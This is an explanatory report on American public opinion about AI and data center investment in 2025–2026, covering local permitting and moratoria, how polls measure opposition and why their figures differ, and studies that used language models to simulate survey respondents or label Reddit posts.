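# Public opinion on AI in the United States and the politics of the industry's investment

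## Why a privately funded industry needs public consent

In June 2026, 52 percent of US adults said they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 9 percent felt more excited than concerned. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) by the investor Fitzgerald, who added up the forecasts the companies gave in October.

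Spending of this kind is called capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Google's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, most of it for servers, networking equipment and data centers. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including software for training and using AI models.

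Because the AI industry's money is private, Congress cannot cut it off as it can a space program's, and voters never had the chance to refuse it. But the industry still needs public bodies to approve each building at its proposed site and to keep its products legal. Officials who answer to voters, directly or through whoever appointed them, make most of those decisions. Public consent in this sense requires much less than popularity. A company can build a great deal even if most people dislike what it is doing, as long as few of the people who could stop it choose to do so.

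### The decisions a data center needs

Every data center in the United States is built in a county, as the National Association of Counties points out in *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026). No single federal statute governs where one may go. In *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, Scott (2026) describes a mix of local, state and federal approvals, most of them under general rules for commercial buildings, utilities and pollution.

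| What the company needs | Who decides | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for the use | Town, city or county | Zoning rules, special use permits, public hearings |
| A grid connection | Local utility, under a state utility commission; federal regulators for interstate transmission | Approval of large connections, grid upgrades and rates |
| Water | Local water system; the state, for wells and river intakes | Service agreement or withdrawal permit |
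| Environmental permits | Mostly state agencies, often applying federal law | Permits for generator emissions and wastewater |
| Tax relief | State legislature; local bodies for property tax | Exemptions and abatements |
| Laws that allow AI products | State legislatures and Congress; the president, through orders to federal agencies | Statutes and executive orders |

Zoning gives local governments their strongest leverage over data centers. A county that requires special use permits can refuse each project on its merits. According to Vimalanathan (2026), in *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers*, McIntosh County, on the Georgia coast, adopted this requirement in November 2026, and developers there must now obtain a permit and face a public hearing. In April, Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, said in OPB's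 *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that only local governments could turn a data center down. By August, however, two states had ordered pauses.

A veto point is a stage at which a public body or the voters can stop a project. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, used one in September 2025, when four of its five members voted against a $7 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital (Lord 2026, *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*). But a rejection at one veto point does not always stop a project. OpenAI and Oracle still broke ground in the township in 2026 (Keith 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*).

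Getting electricity involves more bodies. Most data centers buy power from the local utility, a monopoly whose rates a state or local regulator must approve. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes how utilities handle applications from large customers. The utility checks whether the grid could carry the extra demand in the few hours of the year when it is under most strain, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If it could not, the customer must wait for new lines or power plants, which usually take several years longer to build than the data center. Regulators also decide how much of the cost other customers pay, which is why household electricity bills are part of the debate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale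 power markets and interstate transmission, except in most of Texas, whose grid is separate from its neighbors'.

A developer can try to bypass the utility by building a power plant on the site. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would use on-site power. By mid-2026, however, only 2.2 percent of the announced on-site power capacity was running. An on-site plant also still needs government permits, mostly from state and local agencies.

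Municipal water systems have less freedom than zoning boards to refuse a data center. They supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that US data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). In many states, they must serve customers within their area if they have the capacity and the water rights. A developer who would rather drill wells or draw from a river may need a state or local permit.

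A data center project can legally go ahead without tax relief, but it becomes more expensive if the legislature repeals an exemption. Most states offer such relief. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) counted 38 states with data center tax incentives in May 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that wants states to repeal them, counts 40, but includes other subsidies, such as special utility rates. The sums are large enough to matter to both sides. Scott cites a 2023 study by Virginia's legislative auditors, which found that data centers had avoided nearly $1 billion in sales tax.

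AI products depend on statutes, and the federal government and some states disagree about who should write them. Several states have passed AI laws that the Trump administration considers a burden on the industry. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states that enforce "onerous" ones. As Scott notes, the order does not itself void any state law.

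### Pauses and overrides

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building a kind of project. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose one on large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for them for up to a year. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that the threshold for the suspension is 50 megawatts, about what 40,000 average homes use by Scott's conversion.

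A moratorium's effect depends on what it halts. Commissioners in Iron County, Utah, voted to pause new data center applications for six months. A week later, after months of debate, they unanimously approved a data center near Cedar City (Thurgood, 2026, *Iron County has approved a new data center near Cedar City*).

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, instead takes decisions away from the governments closest to the site. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted state and local AI laws for ten years. Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group critical of the bill, argues that some of its language also covered data centers. People called this provision an "AI moratorium" too, but they meant a halt on regulation, not construction. President Trump signed the final law without the provision on July 4,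 2025.

States hold a similar power over their own towns. A West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress will do the same to the states. It could probably regulate where data centers are built under its power over interstate commerce, but no court has ruled on this, as Legis1 notes in a summary of a Congressional Research Service report. The law firm Bracewell (2026) sees precedents in the fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes that for now the president's orders to speed up federal permits leave land use, zoning and utility regulation with the states.

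### What people have opinions about

Officials who hold these powers pay more attention to some kinds of opinion than to others. An attitude is what a person thinks of something. Pew measures attitudes when it asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) gives an example of high salience: Annette Singh and Annie Cannelongo, two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, planned to vote in November 2026 with data centers at the top of their minds. A county commissioner may have more to fear from a few hundred such voters than from a large majority who dislike AI but vote on schools and taxes.

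Commentators often conflate opinions of AI as a technology, of the companies that make it, and of nearby data centers. Pew's 52 percent concerns the technology. A May 2026 Gallup poll, cited by the National Association of Counties, found that seven in ten Americans did not want a data center near them. Neither figure measures what people think of Meta or OpenAI as companies.

People's opinions of AI can differ from their use of it and from their opinions of data centers. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, but 55 percent of that age group told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. A resident who objects to the hum of a data center's cooling equipment would object just as much if the computers stored only email and family photographs. Someone else may distrust AI and still welcome the property tax revenue from a data center.

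Bills in Congress differ in whether they target AI companies or data centers. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI firms to give a 50 percent equity stake to a public fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Other bills would make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity, whatever their computers are used for. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez linked data centers to concerns about AI itself when they proposed a bill to stop data center construction nationwide until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI.

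Campaigns have good reason to blur these distinctions, because a data center gives a candidate one visible target for several grievances. Wilson (2026), reporting for Pluribus News, lists three that political strategists see: the billionaires who pay for the building, the AI inside it, and higher power and water bills. A vote against a data center may therefore express any of the three, and no one can tell which from the result alone.

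The support gap is the difference between how much the industry is investing and how much the public supports that investment. It can be described but not calculated, because dollars and percentages share no unit and nobody knows what level of approval a $700 billion program would require. Pew's question also did not mention investment, so a person who answered "more concerned" may not object to the spending.

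The trends in spending and public opinion are easier to compare. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Public concern changed little over a similar period. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 50 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. The margin of error, which allows for chance variation in sampling, was 1.8 percentage points for the later survey alone, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

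### From ChatGPT to the 2026 elections

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38 percent that December to 52 percent the following summer and has stayed near that level, though the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise. Data centers were not yet a national controversy. As late as 2024, according to the National Association of Counties, a county seeking growth might have seen one as a gift.

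On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the attempt at preemption failed, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power lines and plants that serve them. The Saline Township vote followed in September, and the order against state AI laws in December.

By the next spring the White House was also trying to reassure people about their electricity bills. On March 4, 2026, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

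States led by governors of both parties restricted data centers that summer. New York's moratorium came in July, and on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", ordered a pause until officials had audited the data centers seeking to join the Texas grid. Two weeks later Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had courted the industry for years, imposed new restrictions on it. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes both reversals alongside attacks from the governors' election opponents, a Democrat in Texas and a Republican in Pennsylvania.

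The industry could reach voters through political spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by June, AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into campaigns. Large donations can legally go to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. For instance, an AI investor could give $10 million to a super PAC that buys advertisements praising a Senate candidate, but the super PAC could not give any of that money to her campaign.

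Americans voted on November 3, 2026. Only days earlier, Amazon and Google had told investors to expect still higher capital spending in 2027.

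## How surveys measure opinion on AI, and why their numbers differ

In March 2026, 71 percent of the adults Gallup (2026) interviewed opposed an AI data center in their area. Seven months later, after opposition had grown, Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reported a poll in which only 50 percent were opposed, even though the question was about data centers within three miles of home. Both results can be accurate, because a published percentage depends on who answered, what the pollster asked, which answers people could choose and how the pollster weighted the responses. These factors can shift a result by much more than the published margin of error.

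### From a sample to a percentage

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Gallup drew its sample by dialing random telephone numbers, at least 80 percent of them cell phones. Pew and the research company SSRS instead maintain probability panels. They pick home addresses at random, invite residents to join, and survey the members, mostly online. SSRS conducted the survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

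Members of an opt-in panel volunteer to join. A company such as YouGov then chooses a group of them who resemble the population in age, education and other traits. This is cheaper than probability sampling, but nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in the panel. If people who join panels think differently about AI from otherwise similar people who do not, matching on age and education will not correct the error. Probability samples have a related weakness, because most people pollsters contact do not respond.

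After the interviews, the pollster weights the answers. If adults under 30 make up 10 percent of respondents but 20 percent of the population, each of their answers counts double. Gallup weights by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, party identification and type of phone service. Weighting reduces bias on those traits but makes the result less precise, because a few people's answers may count for a lot.

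### The margin of error

The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. Pollsters usually quote the margin for *p* = 50 percent, where it is widest. The design effect measures how much weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of a result, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. A design effect of 2 means 1,000 interviews are as informative as 500 would be in a simple random sample.

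Gallup interviewed 1,000 people and reports a margin of error of 4 percentage points, which it says includes design effects. Without them, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 points. Squaring the ratio of 4 to 3.1 gives a design effect of about 1.7, so Gallup's 1,000 interviews were as precise as about 600 from a simple random sample. This estimate is rough because Gallup rounds its margins to whole points. Annenberg's margin of 3.5 points for 1,320 respondents also implies a design effect of 1.7.

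The design effect from weighting is roughly 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Caltech published a mean weight of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters from YouGov's opt-in panel. Those figures give a design effect of 1.25 and a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, which matches the margin Caltech reported. Caltech warns that this margin leaves out bias from who joins the panel and who responds.

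Some pollsters also leave the design effect out of their margins of error. Napolitan News Service (2026) weighted its sample of 1,000 registered voters but reported a margin of 3.1 points, which is what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample of that size. A smaller reported margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better poll.

The change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey alone, because both have sampling error. Pew, for example, found that concern about AI rose from 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026, in surveys of 5,023 and 3,488 adults. If the design effect was the same in both years, the later survey's margin of 1.8 points implies an earlier one of about 1.5. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squares, √(1.5² + 1.8²), or 2.3 points. The measured change of 2 points is smaller than that, so chance alone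 could have produced it, though concern may also have risen by as much as 4 points.

### Six readings of local opposition

Three other polls in 2026 asked about local data centers in similar terms. They are the University of Virginia's, published in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026); the University of Massachusetts Amherst's, published in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026); and CNBC's, reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In the table, quotation marks mark the pollster's wording, and the other entries are paraphrases.

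| Poll | What people were asked about | Date in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support | Neither or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, by phone | 71% | 27% | 3%, not offered as a choice |
| National Security Institute | "a new data center in your local area to support artificial intelligence" | Published June 17 | About 3,200 adults | 65% | Under 20% | About 17% |
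| Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centers in their area | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| UMass Poll | "the construction of an artificial intelligence data center in your local community" | Published September 14 | 1,000 respondents | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| CNBC, in Political Wire | An AI data center within 10 miles of home | Published October 24 | Voters | 63% | 13% | About 24% |
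| Politico | Data centers within three miles of home | Published in October | Adults | 50% | Not given | Not given |

Four of the six readings fall between 61 and 65 percent, a spread not much wider than chance could produce. Chance alone does not explain Gallup's and Politico's readings. Gallup's is 10 points above Annenberg's, while the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is only about 5 points.

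The most likely reason for Gallup's high figure is that its survey offered no neutral answer. Annenberg had also run a survey in February and March, around the time of Gallup's, and found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor. Opposition was 22 points lower than in Gallup's survey, and timing is unlikely to explain the difference. But among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72 percent in Gallup's. If Annenberg's undecided respondents had been pressed to choose and had divided as the others did, almost the whole gap would disappear.

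Other differences could have contributed. Gallup's interviewers spoke to people by phone, while most of Annenberg's respondents answered on a screen. Gallup also asked its question in a survey about the environment, after asking how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. That earlier question may have made respondents think of pollution and water use. Separating the effects of these differences would require an experiment that varies one at a time.

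Strong opposition varies less between polls. It was 48 percent in Gallup's poll, 45 percent in the National Security Institute's, 44 percent in Annenberg's summer survey and nearly half in the UMass Poll. A neutral option probably attracts mostly people who would otherwise say "somewhat", so the strongly opposed share is safer to compare across polls.

The distance in the question cannot explain Politico's low reading, because opposition normally rises as the proposed building gets closer. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, 53 percent opposed building data centers nationally, 65 percent in their local area, and 73 to 74 percent near their own home. By that pattern, Politico's three-mile question should have drawn more opposition than CNBC's ten-mile one, but it drew 13 points less in the same month.

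Timing does not explain the difference between the polls either. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026) reports that in Politico's July poll, 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's opposed data centers within three miles. Annenberg's survey, conducted over about the same weeks, found that 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed one in their area. A candidate's voters and a party's supporters are not quite the same groups, but the gaps between the polls are too wide for that to explain much of them.

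The remaining possible explanations are the sample, the answer options and the rest of the wording. The consulting group Public First conducted both Politico's July poll and a survey with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit that favors building data centers. The ITIF survey found 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in support, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Two low results from one firm suggest a house effect, a consistent difference due to how a pollster finds, questions and weights its respondents. But the ITIF survey asked about data centers as one of ten kinds of project, including power plants and shopping malls, and the comparison may have changed the answers.

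### What the wording changes

Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. In its April survey, Change Research described data centers to some respondents as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and to others as places that store and process data, with no mention of AI. Nationally, 35 percent supported building them and 55 percent were opposed when the question mentioned AI, compared with 37 percent in support and 51 percent opposed when it did not. For data centers in the local area or near home, the wording made almost no difference.

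If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between them was about 4 points, so even the national effect on opposition is near the limit of what chance could produce. The experiment provides little evidence that people object to local data centers only because pollsters mention AI. But many respondents may already associate data centers with AI, in which case omitting the word would have little effect.

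Describing the benefits of data centers may affect answers more than mentioning AI does. In May, Napolitan News Service told registered voters that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, and did not mention AI. It found 49 percent in favor of a new data center in their community and 40 percent opposed. A month earlier, Change Research had asked registered voters about local construction in two versions, one that mentioned AI and one that did not, and only about a quarter supported it in either. Since leaving out AI made so little difference in that poll, Napolitan's result more plausibly came from its list of familiar uses. But the two firms used different samples, so this is not a controlled test.

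Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement have a different problem, which pollsters call agreement bias or acquiescence. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports a poll of 4,531 people in which 33 percent agreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing and 64 percent disagreed. Agreement bias would have raised the 33 percent, so the real balance was, if anything, more negative. The opposite statement, that rapid building was mainly a bad thing, could have exaggerated opposition. Gallup and the UMass Poll avoided the problem by naming both sides in the question.

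### Who paid for the poll

An organization with a stake in the answer can choose both the question and which results to emphasize. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), by the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, found that voters supported data centers "powered by clean energy" by a margin of 25 points. This measures support for that particular offer but does not show that voters would support an ordinary proposal, because the wording removes one of the main objections and omits any cost or delay that clean power might involve. The survey had 5,428 respondents and a stated margin of error of 1.3 points, but a larger sample does not make a question more balanced.

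In June, the polling firm Global Strategy Group described voters' views as "deeply fluid" in a memo for Climate Power, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026). The firm also urged decision-makers to push for data centers that run on wind and solar power. Climate Power hopes to change voters' views, so it has an interest in calling them fluid. Pollsters without that interest also support the claim, as the next part shows.

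The ITIF survey deserves more trust on this point because its result went against its sponsor's wishes. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, compares data centers to highways and argues that the country cannot lead in AI while opposing data centers, but ITIF published a survey in which a data center had less support than any of the nine other projects. Sponsorship could still have affected the wording, but a supporter of data centers would be unlikely to word a question so that they came last.

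### How firmly people hold these opinions

Most people who answer a survey question about a local data center are judging a hypothetical one. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), only 23 percent of Americans thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8 percent who knew there was. *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (CBS News, 2026) reports that few people said they knew a lot about data centers. Pew's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that views had soured since January but that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. In Napolitan's poll, 28 percent of registered voters didn't know or weren't certain what a data center was. The pollster gave them a one-sentence description and then asked for their opinion, and only 11 percent of the whole sample answered "not sure".

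Opinions formed during an interview have some value, because a person who knows very little about data centers may still vote against one. But these opinions can change when people hear about an actual project, with a known site, tax payment and water source, and a national poll cannot predict in which direction.

To gauge how firm people's views were, the National Security Institute asked respondents who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million. The question separates people who might bargain from people who probably would not. The amounts are less reliable, because the offer was hypothetical and respondents had an incentive to name a high price.

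### Asking AI models instead of people

Polls are expensive, and a county's residents are hard to survey in large numbers, so researchers have tried substitutes. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) replaced respondents with language models instructed to answer as particular residents.

The researchers began with census data for two counties. The census gives separate totals for age, income, housing and other traits, so they used a standard statistical method to estimate how these traits combine in individual people. From the estimates they generated 1,000 fictional residents per county. They then gave a model each resident's profile, facts about the county and a description of a proposed 100-megawatt data center, and asked it 13 questions. The exercise, including repeat runs with two other models, cost $36.20 in fees.

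OpenAI's GPT-5 simulated survey answers for Taylor County, Texas, that were 44 percent supportive, 2 percent opposed and 54 percent neutral. Its answers for Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, were 10 percent supportive and 15 percent opposed. The researchers set these results beside a 2025 national poll of real people by the news site Heatmap, in which 44 percent were supportive and 42 percent opposed. They rightly reject a direct comparison, since that poll covered the whole country and offered no neutral answer. But they had no survey of either county, so there is no evidence that the simulated percentages are close to residents' views.

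The results also depended on the model, even when the fictional residents and the project were the same. Alibaba's Qwen-Max rated the project's economic effects as positive in 91 percent of its Taylor County answers, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5. About 40 percent of GPT-5's answers expressed distrust of government oversight, while almost none of Qwen's did. Simulating more residents would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of model. With *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but that would measure only how much one model's answers vary, not how far they are from Texans' opinions.

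The researchers designed a correction that could have helped, but they lacked the money to carry it out. They would have surveyed a small number of real residents, measured how far the simulated results missed, and used the size of the errors to put a range around later predictions. Their main evidence of accuracy is that the models' responses covered the same topics that people raise, especially water and utility bills. This is weak evidence, because the instructions had already described the project's energy use and its environmental and economic effects. Wu and colleagues propose the method as an early screening tool and acknowledge that it may not substitute for residents' own voices. Its output could be useful as a list of questions to raise at a first public meeting, but it has no demonstrated accuracy as an estimate of local opposition.

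### Reading opinion from Reddit

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and had a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, label each post by its stance. The model labeled 31 percent as against data centers, 12 percent as in favor and 57 percent as taking no stance.

To check the labels, two people classified 300 of the posts themselves. Their agreement with each other was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.656. The model followed the labeling rules fairly well, though less consistently than a second person would.

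The labeling rules are a larger problem. A post that reported the rejection of a data center counted as "against", even if its author only wanted to share the news, and a post that mentioned a benefit counted as "favor". When the researchers looked for reasons for support, they kept only 12 of the 96 "favor" posts, because the others fit no common theme or seemed mislabeled. The 12 included investment tips and a story about a couple in Essex, England, who heat their home with a small data center in the garden shed.

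Reddit posts also don't represent a defined population, as a survey sample does. One person can write many posts, most people write none, and some of the people posting lived in Canada or Britain. The researchers removed posts that drew no comments, which favors subjects that provoke an argument. They state that Reddit users do not represent the communities affected. A margin of error can't account for these problems, because its formula assumes random selection.

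The data are better suited to studying attention than opinion. Posts against data centers drew 43,946 comments, compared with 5,154 for posts in favor, and the gap in volume widened over the 86 weeks tracked. But the researchers did not classify the comments, so a long thread under a critical post may include many people defending the data center.

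## What Americans expect AI to do

Pew has asked US adults the same question about AI in daily life every year since 2021, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has changed. The table shows the answers in percent, followed by the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65 and over |
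|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. Over that year, the share of Americans who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who felt more excited fell by 5, so most of the net change came from people with mixed feelings.

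Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for a single age group, but the older group's concern fell in every survey after 2023, so its decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pew's question does not measure intensity, so someone who was already "more concerned" in 2023 could be much more alarmed by 2026 and still give the same answer. Other polls show more recent changes. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39 percent said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but close to the 40 percent in 2023. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in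 their own daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Concern has not spread much since 2023, but it has probably become more intense among some people.

### The country, themselves and their jobs

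Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026, that asked about the next 20 years. It found that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16 percent a positive one, while 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves and 23 percent a positive one. Many others expected good and bad in equal measure or were not sure.

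Many Americans use AI despite being wary of it. In a Pew survey, 49 percent of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent said they used them daily. The increase is approximate because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about them. Users mostly find chatbots helpful. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

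Job losses are one of Americans' largest worries about AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while only 5 percent expected more. Gallup found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Fewer people fear for their own job. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 41 percent of employed adults were worried about losing work or hours to AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who shares that worry, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

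In late 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI. Forty-eight percent ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for the technology (Anthropic, 2026). Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 percent, followed by people coming to depend on AI for their thinking, at 56 percent.

### Thirteen areas of life

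The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed data on these expectations. It covers what kind of impact respondents expected AI to have on 13 areas over the next ten years. The table below shows its net scores, which are the percentage who expected a positive impact minus the percentage who expected a negative one.

| Area | Survey in 2026 | Positive | Negative | Net |
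|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 57% | 16% | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | Spring | 24% | 31% | −7 |
| Education and skill development | Summer | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| The economy | Spring | 19% | 38% | −19 |
| The creative arts | Spring | 22% | 43% | −21 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 14% | 38% | −24 |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17% | 48% | −31 |
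| Environmental protection | Summer | 15% | 48% | −33 |
| US competition with China | Spring | 5% | 43% | −38 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 12% | 51% | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12% | 58% | −46 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11% | 61% | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 69% | −63 |

Annenberg warns against reading the list as a single ranking because it asked about seven areas in the spring and six in the summer. A difference of a few points between areas from different surveys means little. But the gap of more than 100 points between medical research and privacy is too large for timing to explain, especially since overall expectations for AI hardly changed between the surveys.

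The score for competition with China is hard to interpret. A "negative impact" on competition could mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, and 30 percent of respondents were not sure. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was, so some of Annenberg's respondents may have meant that the United States would fall behind.

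Fifty-seven percent of both Democrats and Republicans expect AI to have a positive impact on medicine. The parties differ on government services, where slightly more Republicans expect a positive impact than a negative one (31 to 26 percent), while Democrats are about twice as likely to expect a negative impact (37 to 18 percent).

### Regulate, slow down or pause

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on what pollsters ask. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said it had done about the right amount and 8 percent said it had done too much. When Rutgers offered a trade-off, a smaller majority, 59 percent, said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

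Similar majorities of Americans say AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. In that survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew found 63 percent saying "too quickly" in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71 percent for an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

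Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI, but most voters favor caution when a poll asks them to choose between the two. Pew found that 43 percent thought U.S. leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and another 34 percent thought it was somewhat important. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, while two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

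In some polls, about two-thirds of Americans support a pause on more powerful AI, a stronger measure than regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, in which 67 percent favored a pause and 16 percent opposed it. The proposal was to halt work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, only until stronger regulations existed. The question attributed the idea to "some experts", which may have increased support.

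The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants strict limits on superhuman AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100 percent, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both policies, apparently because they judged each one separately and did not have to choose between them.

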